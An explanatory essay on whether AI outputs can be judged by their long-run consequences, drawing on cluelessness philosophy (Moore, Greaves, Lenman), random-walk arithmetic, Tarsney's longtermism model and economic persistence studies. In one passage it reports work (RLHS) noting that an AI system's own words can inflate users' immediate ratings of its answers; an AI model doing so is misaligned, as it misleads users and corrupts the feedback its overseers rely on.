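# Cluelessness about long-run consequences and the evaluation of AI outputs by their outcomes

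## What does judging an AI output by its consequences involve?

Outcome-based evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) means judging what an AI system produces by its actual or expected consequences, compared with those of what the system could have produced instead. Most people would call advice good if those who took it ended up better off, and would judge a computer program or a persuasive argument in much the same way. But consequences continue after people stop measuring them, and most are too far in the future for anyone to foresee. Ethicists call this problem cluelessness. G. E. Moore was already worried about it in 1903, as the Oxford philosopher Greaves recounts in *Cluelessness*, and philosophers still disagree about whether it defeats judgment by consequences altogether.

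Suppose a woman with a secure job is offered a better-paid one in another city, at a young firm that might fold. She describes this to an AI system and asks whether she should go, and the system recommends that she take the offer. If we judge that answer by its consequences, our verdict depends on when we make it.

- After a minute there is a rating: she clicks the thumbs-up, or she doesn't.
- After a month an evaluator could find out whether she followed the advice and handed in her notice.
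- After ten years there is her income to look at, her health, and her family, which may include a partner she met in the new city.
- After a century she is dead. What remains to count is her descendants, along with everything that they and the people around them have done.

These consequences differ in kind as well as in when they occur. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) separates the behaviour of a system, changes in how people use it, and outcomes for users, and treats none of them as a substitute for another. Her handing in her notice shows at most that the answer had some influence, not that the influence was good.

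The horizon is the period within which an evaluator counts effects, and changing it can reverse the verdict. If someone moves to a new city on an AI's advice, the first year may bring mostly expenses and loneliness, but the next nine may more than make up for it. The idea of a consequence doesn't determine which horizon is right.

### Approval and outcomes

In practice, developers rely heavily on the rating. They collect people's preferences between answers, usually during or just after a conversation, and train the system to produce more of what people preferred. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google criticise this practice for assuming that what users like in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. But the woman with the job offer rates the answer before she has resigned, and so before she knows how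 her decision turns out.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to collect one rating after a user's conversation with an AI and another once the user seemed to have acted on the answer. The topics it tracked included career advice. Over two weeks, when people revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it. A study with eight participants can only hint at the direction of such changes, but it does show that the two ratings can differ.

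Approval-time evaluation means judging an output by whether an evaluator approves of it when the system produces it. The evaluator can still consider long-run effects. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which an overseer scores each action by how much it seems to improve future prospects, without using any observation of what the action led to. The overseer can put enormous effort into the forecast, such as by using prediction markets or entire research projects. Similarly, for *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters imagined that a person followed each piece of advice for the next few months, and then ranked the advice by its long-run benefit.

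The two sorts of evaluation therefore overlap. Someone who approves of an answer because she expects it to do good is evaluating it in both ways, but she isn't checking whether it does good.

Her forecast is also open to influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, hold that the value of an answer often lies in what the user's later decisions bring about, and not in the text itself. An immediate rating then contains a guess about the future, and the AI system's own words can inflate the guess, which is why they propose hindsight feedback, a rating given after the evaluator has seen real or simulated consequences. They write the user's utility as a sum over time:

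U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), from t = k to t = k + N

Here k is the moment the conversation ends, sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does then, and r is how good that is by the user's own preferences. N is the horizon, which has to be long enough for the user to experience the outcome. Scoring outcomes is manageable for a shopping assistant. Liang and colleagues scored a simulated purchase at −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required, at 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise at the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Nobody has a comparable scoring rule for moving to another city.

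The remaining symbol, γ, is a discount factor, and it can make the far future look more tractable than it is. If γ is 0.97 a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit now. Choosing this γ gives the later benefit less weight without making the benefit any smaller.

### Compared with what?

Greaves notes that when we compare two options, the effect that matters is the difference between what each would bring about. If the woman is lonely in the new city, her loneliness counts against the answer only to the extent that she would have been less lonely at home.

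Judging an AI output by its consequences involves comparing how a person's life went after receiving it with how it would have gone after a different output, and nobody can observe both. Quiggin (2003), in *Word for Wednesday*, raised this problem against philosophers who judge acts by their actual results, because even in retrospect one cannot know what the other decision would have led to. The objection seems unanswerable for a single person. With many people, an evaluator can give half of them one answer and half the other and compare the average results, but only over the period the evaluator is able to wait.

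Comparing two answers also differs from comparing two lives, because the system only influences whether she moves. Suppose the probability that she moves is 0.4 if she hears "stay" and 0.6 if she hears "go". Answering "go" instead of "stay" then raises the probability of a move by 0.2, and deserves credit or blame for a fifth of whatever difference moving makes.

One could go further and hold that another person's decision breaks the causal chain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman receives a set of steak knives from a friend. The pattern on them reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Most people, and the law, would attribute the death to her and not to the gift. An evaluator who counted only the consequences that don't depend on someone else's decision would have a much easier job, but would have almost nothing to count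 for advice and persuasion, which work only through other people's decisions.

Now let A₁ be the answer "go" and A₂ the answer "stay", and let V(A) be the value of everything that follows if the system gives answer A. The difference between them splits at the horizon T:

V(A₁) − V(A₂) = D(up to T) + R(after T)

D is the difference that arises before the horizon T, and R is the remainder. Suppose T is ten years and D is +2 in some unit of well-being. "Go" was then the better answer overall if R is above −2, and the worse one if R is below −2. The evaluator's task is a little easier because anything that would be the same either way can be ignored, so nobody has to value the entire future.

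An effect is foreseeable if the evidence makes it more likely under one option than under the other, however distant it is. The horizon therefore doesn't separate what people can foresee from what they can't. A freak bus crash next week is well inside T, but nobody can foresee it. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who lazily skips the check on a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later. The leak is far outside T, but it is foreseeable, since the whole reason for checking tanks is that they might leak.

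### Actual and expected consequences

An answer is objectively better than another if its actual consequences are better over all time. It is subjectively better if it has the higher expected value on the evidence available when the system gives it. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the new job has a 0.7 probability of working out, which is worth +10 to her, and a 0.3 probability of ending because the firm folds, which is worth −8. Moving then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−8) = 4.6, which is 1.6 more than the certain 3 she gets by staying. Answering "go" rather than "stay" raises the probability that she moves by 0.2, so its expected advantage is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32.

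Then the firm folds, and moving turns out 11 worse than staying would have been. Does that make the advice bad? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a parallel case in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Others conclude that rightness must depend on foreseeable or likely consequences. Parfit thinks that blame, at least, depends on what was predictable. In his example, a drunk driver who causes someone to lose a leg is still to blame even if the injury later keeps the victim out of a war that would have killed him.

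A practical argument supports the same view. Reducing Suffering's *instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* argues that the point of assessing a past decision is to influence later ones, and a choice with the best expected value remains the one to make next time. This fits AI systems rather well, since developers use assessments of old answers to shape new ones. A developer who penalised the system for this one collapse would push it towards worse advice on future offers of the same kind.

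A bad outcome can still be evidence that the probabilities were wrong. One folded firm is weak evidence against the 0.3 figure. If sixty out of a hundred such firms fold, the figure was wrong. With a failure rate of 0.6, moving is worth −0.8, and the system should have recommended staying.

Judging an answer differs from choosing one because the system has to choose before anything has happened, while an evaluator may look back. Consequentialists, who hold that consequences settle what is right, commonly separate a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return is the criterion of a good investment but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund. Similarly, someone could hold that actual consequences over all time settle which answer was better, and still want the system to choose its answers by rule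 of thumb. That position is coherent, but it leaves the evaluator with nothing to measure unless something measurable tracks those consequences.

### How a short delay changes who exists

R may not be negligible, even if the job question seems to have no further effects after ten years. The best-known reason for thinking so comes from reproductive biology.

Each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) estimate that about 200 million sperm compete to fertilise the egg, and that a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one does. Suppose the woman takes the job. On her first morning, she drives to work in a city where she would not otherwise have been, and the cars behind her reach the next lights slightly later than they would have. If one of those drivers is going to conceive a child that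 night, the moment of conception shifts too, and a different child comes into existence. MacAskill and Mogensen call an act identity-affecting when it affects which people ever exist.

Parfit notes that television closed down an hour early during the British miners' strike of 1974, which affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thought that a choice between two national energy policies would affect more and more births over time, until after two centuries nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. He also asked how many people today could truly claim that they would have been born if railways had never existed.

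A single commuter affects fewer people than a national policy does, and the published estimates of how much disturbance it takes to alter a conception are rough. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, suggest that affecting 7,500 person-days is probably enough. MacAskill and Mogensen's figure is 700,000, some ninety times higher. Neither figure fits well with its own assumptions. Wiblin and Harris assume a life of 30,000 days with two children, which gives one conception per 15,000 person-days. If the woman's daily drive slightly changes the schedules of fifty strangers, she reaches 15,000 person-days in 300 days. She would need about 38 years to reach 700,000, but that calculation ignores MacAskill and Mogensen's own point that a slight change to someone's day carries over into their later days. She may also alter a conception without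 affecting any strangers' schedules, by having a child with someone she met in the new city.

The changes then spread as the new child grows up, gets in other people's way and shifts later conceptions. Wiblin and Harris expect that within 100 or 200 years practically everyone alive would be a different person. Greaves argues that much of the difference between what one child does in life and what the other would have done matters more than helping an old lady across the road. A career move also matters more than that, but it is hard to believe that it matters more than a whole life, let alone a century of altered lives. So R need not be small, although Shiller argues in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that effects fade if the world contains enough genuine chance, and others have hoped that they cancel out.

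The mechanism also applies to outputs other than advice. For example, an AI system might write one of two working patches for a hospital's booking program. The tests pass today, but one patch sends every patient home a few seconds later than the other would. Or if an AI system persuades a man to vote, his vote is on record by the next morning, but he also gets home twenty minutes late.

An evaluator may be able to measure D in all of these cases, by checking test results or voting records or by waiting ten years. The evaluator cannot measure R, which may be much larger than D and have the opposite sign. What can an evaluator learn about an output from D when R is unknown?

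## Do the effects of an action fade, cancel out or grow?

If R were always small, an evaluator who knew D would know almost everything that matters. People who hope for this say that long-run effects "wash out", but they use the phrase to mean three different things. The effects might fade until they are too small to be worth counting. They might stay large but cancel in fact, with the good ones offsetting the bad ones. Or they might cancel only in expectation. In that case the net effect may be large, but it is as likely to be good as bad, so the possibilities average out to zero.

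If effects fade fast enough or actually cancel out, the answer that did better up to the horizon is almost always objectively better. If they cancel out only in expectation, that answer could easily be objectively worse, and an evaluator could conclude at most that it was subjectively better.

### Fading

In a passage from section 93 of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Greaves quotes at length, Moore argued that an action's effects fade. He thought that as time passes, events depend less on which action someone chose and more on circumstances that are the same either way. An action's immediate effects are prominent changes in a small area, while its later effects are many trifling changes spread over a wide one. Since most very good or very bad things are prominent, it may be probable that the distant differences between two actions won't outweigh an obvious difference between their immediate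 effects.

That conclusion is cautious, and Greaves reads Moore as mostly insisting that somebody needs to defend it if moral judgments are to have any claim to be probable. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* includes another passage from the same section, in which Moore adds that no reasonable person would follow a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries, and that people generally think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good within a few years, months or days. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart was less cautious, writing in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

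Smart's pond analogy doesn't quite suit his purpose, because a ripple gets lower partly by spreading around a longer circle, and spreading alone doesn't reduce the total. If a benefit of 1 is divided into a millionth for each of a million people, it still adds up to 1. Moore could reply that such slight changes have almost no value, but that reply works only if the changes stay slight.

Greaves argues that the effects of an action don't fade. A delay of a few seconds is trivial, but it can lead a couple to conceive a different child, and its effects then become significant again. Greaves also expects the number of people whose identities are changed to rise with each generation. These changes make the argument vivid, but it doesn't strictly need them, since moving a hand might eventually affect where a hurricane forms.

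Thorstad suggests in *The scope of longtermism* that everyday actions may change who exists without much changing how good the available futures are, or how likely each one is. A world with a different eight billion people might be about as good as ours.

Whether that helps depends on how close the two worlds' totals are. Suppose that the value of people's lives varies independently around the same average in both worlds, with a standard deviation of σ for a single life. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 8 billion) × σ, or about 126,000σ. That is tiny when spread over eight billion people, but it is enormous compared with the effect of one answer on one woman's career, which is the comparison the evaluator has to make.

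### Cancelling in fact

Distant effects may be large but offset one another. Greaves tests this idea with the theory of random walks. In a random walk, you toss a coin repeatedly and step forward for heads and back for tails. Here each step represents a distant effect that makes the world better or worse by a fixed amount, and the final position represents the net effect.

Suppose an act has 10,000 distant effects. Each is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. For them to cancel exactly there would have to be 5,000 of each, and anyone who has tossed a lot of coins knows not to expect that. For a large number n of effects, the average size of the net result, ignoring its sign, is approximately

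√(2n/π)

which for 10,000 effects is about 80.

If the act also has a foreseeable benefit of 1, it is better overall when the distant effects sum to 0 or more, and worse when they sum to −2 or less. The sum can't be −1 because an even number of steps always ends on an even number. The distant effects sum to exactly 0 about 0.8% of the time, and the remaining 99.2% splits evenly between positive and negative sums. The act therefore turns out better overall only about 0.8 + 49.6 = 50.4% of the time.

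The idea of cancellation is partly right. A net result of 80 is less than 1% of the 10,000 effects, and with a million effects it would be about 800, or less than 0.1%. As the number of effects increases, the imbalance becomes a smaller share of the total but a larger amount, and the amount is what can outweigh a benefit. Greaves notes in a set of lecture slides that the average net effect is zero, but its average magnitude is far from zero.

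Greaves concludes from this that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another. The economist Tyler Cowen had thought that cancellation adequately answered the worry, at least for big actions. Some arithmetic supports him. With a foreseeable benefit of 200, the total would still be positive about 98% of the time after 10,000 such effects, but only 58% of the time after a million. To keep the same odds, the benefit would have to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of effects, and that number keeps rising long after the benefit has stopped.

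All of these figures assume that a late effect is as large as an early one. Suppose instead that the effects are worth plus or minus 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Their sum can never exceed 1 in either direction, even if every one of them is bad, so they can never reverse a benefit of 1. Between these two cases there are slower kinds of fading:

| Sizes of successive effects | Average net size of 10,000 effects | How often a benefit of 1 survives |
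|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 80 | 50.4% |
| 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/√4, … | 2.5 | 62% |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 1.1 | 75% |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … | 0.5 | always |

So even if Smart is right that effects approach zero, their average net size can still grow without limit as more effects occur, as it does very slowly in the second row. It levels off only if the squares of the sizes have a finite sum, as in the last two rows. Greaves's argument about identities suggests that the real world is closer to the first row, or worse, since later generations contain more altered lives than earlier ones.

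The average net size of 80 also depends heavily on the assumption that the effects are independent. A child who grows up generous will probably do many generous things, so the effects of one altered conception tend to share a sign. If the 10,000 effects come in 100 batches of 100, and all the effects within a batch have the same sign, the average net size rises to about 800. Greaves is aware of this, and treats independence as a concession to the other side.

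Dependence between effects can also make them offset each other. If the woman turns the job down, the firm will hire somebody else, who will do much of the same work. If every effect of size 1 immediately caused an opposite effect of the same size, the total would never be more than 1 from zero. The effects would then cancel in fact, but because some process restores the balance, not because there are many of them.

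A slight bias matters even more. If each of the 10,000 effects has a 51% chance of being good, the expected total is +200, and the act turns out better about 98% of the time. Knowing of such a bias would tell an evaluator something very valuable about R, and the distant effects would no longer cancel in that evaluator's expectation.

### How long a difference lasts

The difference an action makes may also last at full strength until something ends it. Tarsney models this possibility to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very long run. In his example, a philanthropist could spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or years of life in full health. Or she could fund research on pandemics that might end civilisation.

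The research makes a difference only if civilisation still exists in a thousand years when it otherwise wouldn't have. Tarsney gives this a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the probability of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, and uses it to make the case for longtermism harder to establish.

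Later events can then nullify the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, in the world where civilisation had ended, a new one might arise, through another intelligent species on Earth or settlers from elsewhere. After either event, it no longer matters in expectation whether the research succeeded. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the probability that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). For a civilisation that never leaves Earth, the expected value of the research is

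EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = 500 million years

where p is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, v is the value of civilisation per year, and the upper limit is roughly when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. Tarsney counts in units of 10,000 life years, so that the health programme is worth 1 and v is 600,000. Multiplying p by v gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the integral is roughly 1/r. The research therefore beats the health programme only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, which is one nullifying event every 83 million years. That is a lot to ask of a species on a single planet.

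The result changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney adds a term for the stars within reach:

EV = p × ∫ [v + w × n(t)] e^(−rt) dt

Here n(t) is the number of stars that settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light have reached by time t, and w is the value per star per year, which he sets at 30,000 units. The number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so a lasting difference becomes more valuable over time. The threshold for r rises to about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Exponential decay still eventually outpaces cubic growth, so with one event every 100,000 years, nearly all of the value arrives within the first one or two million years.

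Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that uncertainty about it favours the research. Even if space settlement has a probability of only one in a thousand, and r has the same probability of being one in a million or less if settlement happens, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. However, this advantage depends on unlikely scenarios whose joint probability may be 10⁻¹⁸ or lower, and he is uneasy about basing the conclusion on them.

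The exponential also applies on a human scale. Suppose that after moving, the woman would go back to her old life at a rate of 0.1 a year, and that if she had stayed, she would have made a similar move anyway at a rate of 0.1 a year. Either event ends the difference that the answer made to how she lives, so the rates add to give r = 0.2. The probability that this difference lasts ten years is then e⁻², or about 14%.

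But it ends only that difference. If she had a child in the new city, the child still exists after she goes home. Tarsney models how an intended, predictable effect fades, while Greaves is concerned with everything that follows from an action. The intended effect can vanish while the total effects keep growing. Tarsney also mentions a case in which a predictable effect persists despite random changes. If a society's moral values drift at random, one push in the right direction leaves them, on average, one step better at every later date than they would otherwise have been.

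Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* gives three reasons for ignoring effects a billion or more years away. One resembles Tarsney's decay. A donation today can produce a trillion extra happy lives a billion years from now only if an unbroken chain of events connects the two. If the chain has an even chance of breaking in each century, the probability that it lasts that long is below 1 in 10^1,000,000. Even if it has a 99% chance of lasting through each million years, the probability is only 0.004%.

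Numbers like these depend heavily on being sure of the rate. If there is a 1% chance that some institution or settlement is permanent, the probability that it lasts a billion years is at least 1%. Schwitzgebel would probably answer that a billion years is long enough for something to go wrong with anything, and that seems right for most human projects.

His argument from infinity is closer to the random walk. If the universe lasts forever, each act may have infinitely many good and bad effects, and their running total never settles. The ratio of good to bad effects may settle, but at the same value for giving to charity as for burning down a neighbour's house. If we assign even a small probability to such a universe, the expected value of both acts is undefined. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts effects over all time, but not for an evaluator who stops at a finite horizon.

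Schwitzgebel's remaining argument is that for every story about how an act helps or harms the distant future, one can invent an equally plausible story in which it does the opposite. A nuclear war, for example, might frighten the survivors into ten thousand years of caution. This argument is about what anyone can justifiably expect, not about whether the effects fade. He accepts that chaotic effects may go on forever, and he thinks cautious guesses about the next thousand years are worth making.

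### Evidence from economic history

Economists in the field of persistence studies have tried to find out how long real effects last. Thorstad uses their results to argue for "rapid diminution", meaning that as long-run impacts get larger, their probability falls faster than their size rises. For example, if an act's long-run impact is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance that it saves more than fifty lives is below one in a million. Thorstad uses "washing out" only for effects that cancel out in expectation.

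His most striking evidence comes from the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, which devastated parts of both countries. Half a century later, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

This is good evidence that some large and terrible effects fade from the statistics, but weaker evidence that they fade altogether. The people who repopulated Hiroshima were not the people who died there, and some would otherwise have lived in other towns. Comparing areas within a country also can't reveal an effect on the country as a whole. Thorstad agrees that the atomic bombings had significant long-term effects, since they ended a major war.

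The slave trade is a leading example of lasting effects. Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million people from Africa across the Atlantic and another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, estimated how many came from each present-day country. Shipping records show the port of departure, but many captives came from further inland, so he combined these records with sale registers, court records and other documents that give captives' ethnic identities. He found that the countries that lost the most people are the poorest today.

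That correlation might mean only that traders took people from places that were already poor and stayed poor. But Nunn looked at population densities before the trades and at the work of African historians, and both suggest that traders tended to take more people from the more developed areas. He also used each country's sailing distance to the nearest slave markets, which affected how many people traders took. If that distance has no other influence on income today, it can help to isolate the effect of the trade. These estimates also pointed to harm.

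Nunn also proposes a mechanism. Villages that had been forming federations began to raid one another for captives. People needed weapons to protect themselves and could get them from Europeans in exchange for slaves, so insecurity led to more raiding. In 1526 the king of Kongo complained to Portugal that kidnappers were seizing even members of his family. As Nunn recounts in a later summary, the king tried and failed to have all Portuguese merchants removed, and the kingdom collapsed after a civil war that lasted from 1665 to 1709. Nunn's data are consistent with a path from raiding to weak states and ethnic division, and from there to poverty. If he is right, the harm lasted because the trade destroyed institutions that might have repaired it.

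The economist Morgan Kelly makes the main statistical objection to such studies. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so fifty countries provide much less information than fifty unrelated observations. Two variables that both vary from north to south will appear to be related even if neither affects the other. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied simple checks for geographic trends to 25 studies from leading journals, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

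Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how easily chance can produce an impressive result. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one a "historical" value and a "modern" value. The two values were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values of each. Conley and Kelly then computed the t-statistic, the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above 2 as significant, and unrelated data should produce one about 5% of the time. In these simulations, the t-statistic was above 2 in 38% of cases and above 4 in 8%.

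Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies, with controls for geographic trends and more cautious standard errors. Only two effects remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. They cite Nunn's paper as a notable example of the literature but stress that they aren't trying to disprove any individual study. An insignificant result means that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" whether history has lasting effects. The same caution applies to the bombed cities, where Thorstad relies on economists' failure to find differences.

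Thorstad adds that the clearest candidates for lasting effects, such as the slave trade, also had immediate effects of comparable importance. These cases don't show that career advice has similarly lasting effects. Moore was right to the extent that most attempts to change the world in a particular direction probably do lose their effect within decades.

Better statistics wouldn't settle Greaves's argument, though, because these studies look for tendencies. Nunn could detect an effect only because the slave trade seems to have pushed many countries in the same direction. If a type of act changes history in a random direction each time, its effects average out across cases, however large each one is. Thorstad gives the example of Rome's destruction of Carthage, which had a major influence on today's world, though it is still very hard to say, more than two thousand years later, whether that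 influence was good or bad.

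## Can an evaluator ignore effects that nobody can foresee?

The distant effects of an answer might cancel in expectation even if they neither fade nor cancel in fact. That would be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which answer was subjectively better. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody is entitled to assume that the effects cancel in expectation. He was attacking consequentialism, but Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so his argument would be a problem for other moral theories too if it worked.

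### Lenman's argument

Lenman's main example, which Shiller quotes, is set in southern Germany around 100 BC. A bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Suppose that Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her then led to the deaths of Hitler's millions of victims. In *The cluelessness objection*, Chappell (2023) replaces the bandit with a doctor who saves the woman's life, so that the dead villagers don't distract from the example.

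Angie need not be unusual to be an ancestor of Hitler. A hundred generations back, his family tree has 2¹⁰⁰ places, or about 10³⁰, which is far more than the number of people alive then. Shiller infers that most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century had Hitler as one of them. A great many rescues from that period may therefore have saved an ancestor of Hitler.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) divide the argument into nine steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

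1. Actions that affect who comes to exist normally have massive consequences that nobody can trace, and so do the actions that lead up to them.
2. Many of the most morally significant actions are like this, and so are a great many trivial ones. The consequences we can foresee are a drop in the ocean.
3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
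5. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust had a dramatic effect on who exists, so we could hardly tell whether that was wrong either.
6. But we can tell that it was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

The objection that the Holocaust could have happened without Hitler may be right, but it only undermines the example. Step 3 is a better target. Greaves accepts almost all of Lenman's claims about actual consequences, because she concludes from the random walk that we can't be much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another. But she thinks consequences can still guide us through their expected value.

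### Cancelling in expectation

Take two possible futures. In E₁ a murderous dictator comes to power in the next century, and in E₂ no such dictator does. The system can answer "go" (A₁) or "stay" (A₂). If the same future would follow either way, it makes no difference to the comparison. That leaves two ways in which the answer could matter:

- "Go" would lead to E₁ and "stay" to E₂. Let the probability of this be p.
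- "Go" would lead to E₂ and "stay" to E₁. Let the probability of this be q.

The contribution to the expected difference between the answers is then

p[V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + q[V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = (p − q)[V(E₁) − V(E₂)]

If p equals q, this is zero, no matter how terrible the dictator is. If the same holds for all unforeseeable effects, together they contribute nothing. Greaves concludes that in such cases the expected value of an action depends entirely on its foreseeable effects.

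The two probabilities have to be almost exactly equal. Suppose "go" has an expected advantage of 0.32 units before the dictator is counted, and the dictator would make the world worse by 10 million units. If p and q are both one in a thousand, the dictator doesn't affect the comparison. But if p is larger than q by just one in ten million, the dictator lowers the expected value of "go" by 1 unit relative to "stay", and "stay" becomes the better answer. "Go" remains better only if p exceeds q by no more than about three in a hundred million. Nobody can measure probabilities that precisely, so the reply needs some other reason to think that they match.

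### The principle of indifference

The obvious reason is that we have no more evidence for one pairing of answers and futures than for the other. This appeals to the principle of indifference, according to which you should give equal credence to mutually exclusive possibilities if your evidence favours none of them. For example, if you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, your credence in heads should surely be a half.

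Lenman objects that the expected-value reply relies on this principle, which he considers false. Greaves admits that without the principle, we could not criticize someone who had a credence of 0.9 that "go" was the answer leading to the dictator, even if that person agreed that there was no reason to think so.

The standard objection to the principle is the problem of multiple partitions. A partition divides the possibilities so that exactly one of them is true. Suppose you know only that Greaves is about to take a book from her shelf and that each book's cover is a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the principle implies that your credence in red should be 1/2. If you list ten colours, it should be 1/10. You can't have both credences, and no list of colours is the natural one, because nothing determines whether turquoise should be listed separately.

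Quantities that vary continuously cause more trouble. Suppose a 60-kilometre drive takes between one and two hours, so that the average speed is between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. You could spread your credence evenly over the possible times or over the possible speeds, and neither choice is obviously wrong. But the probability that the drive takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if you choose times and 2/3 if you choose speeds.

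A different partition can also reverse a decision. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) has an example with two options and two possible states of the world. One option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the expected values are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. Splitting the second state into two versions that differ in some irrelevant way, and giving all three states a probability of 1/3, changes the expected values to 4 and 5, so the other option wins.

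Many philosophers have therefore abandoned the principle. They often hold that credences need support from observed frequencies or from knowledge of how something works. Greaves thinks this is an overreaction, because the paradoxes refute only an unrestricted principle, and almost any true principle is a special case of some false one. She also argues that ordinary science needs indifference reasoning. To estimate from a medical trial how likely a drug is to help, a statistician needs prior probabilities, and usually starts with flat ones. That example is stronger for a new drug than for a familiar disease, where doctors can often start from known rates.

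Her restricted defence relies on a symmetry in effects like Angie's. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a story in which not helping her does, and each step is just as plausible. Greaves finds it intuitively clear that we should give the two stories equal credence, but she admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle in general.

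These pairs avoid the trouble with the book because both sides divide in the same way. "Not red" divides into blue, green and yellow while "red" stays whole, so the probability of red depends on how you divide the possibilities. But if you divide the story about helping into a hundred more detailed stories, the story about not helping also divides into a hundred, and the two sides still match however fine the partition is. Simple cluelessness is ignorance with this symmetry, in which every story about a distant effect of one option has an equally plausible counterpart for the other.

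Others defend indifference with less reliance on intuition. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), concedes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether, not just consequentialism. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, argues that following the principle minimises worst-case expected loss. Suppose you penalise a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A credence of 0.5 then gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, while a credence of 0.9 gets 0.01 if you are right and 0.81 if you are wrong. This gives a cautious person a reason to avoid an arbitrary 0.9, but the calculation starts from a given list of possibilities, so it can't settle how to divide up the colours.

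Shiller's work on chance suggests a different kind of support, based on how history works. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffle fairly, you don't change the probability of drawing any card. Similarly, if the world contains enough genuine chance, Richard's mercy may have made Hitler himself more likely without making it more likely that somebody like him would come to power.

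Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. You toss one repeatedly, but switch coins whenever the result goes against the current coin's bias. On the hundredth toss, the result matches the first coin's bias only about 51% of the time. On the thousandth, your choice of first coin changes the probability of heads by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, far less than the three in a hundred million allowed in the job example.

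People who reject the principle of indifference could still accept this argument, because it is based on a mechanism rather than a lack of evidence. But it works only if later events keep reshuffling the effects of earlier ones. Shiller accepts that some special actions have lasting effects in a definite direction, but doubts that routine actions do.

### The drop and the ocean

Even if p equals q, Lenman thinks that consequentialists should regard the reason to save a life as extremely weak, because one life is so little compared with everything else at stake. Chappell replies that what matters is "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean". If a doctor can save one life, the expected benefit is one life. It is no smaller because billions of other people might fare better or worse for reasons the doctor cannot predict.

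Chappell points out that a risky rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving a million people has a higher expected value than a sure way of saving one person, although the risky rescue will probably save nobody. This example counts against measuring the strength of a reason by how likely an act is to produce the best outcome, and Lenman's view would make more sense if that were the right measure. In the random walk with 10,000 steps, an act with a foreseeable benefit of 1 turned out better only about 50.4% of the time, but it left the world better by 1 on average, just as it would have with no distant effects.

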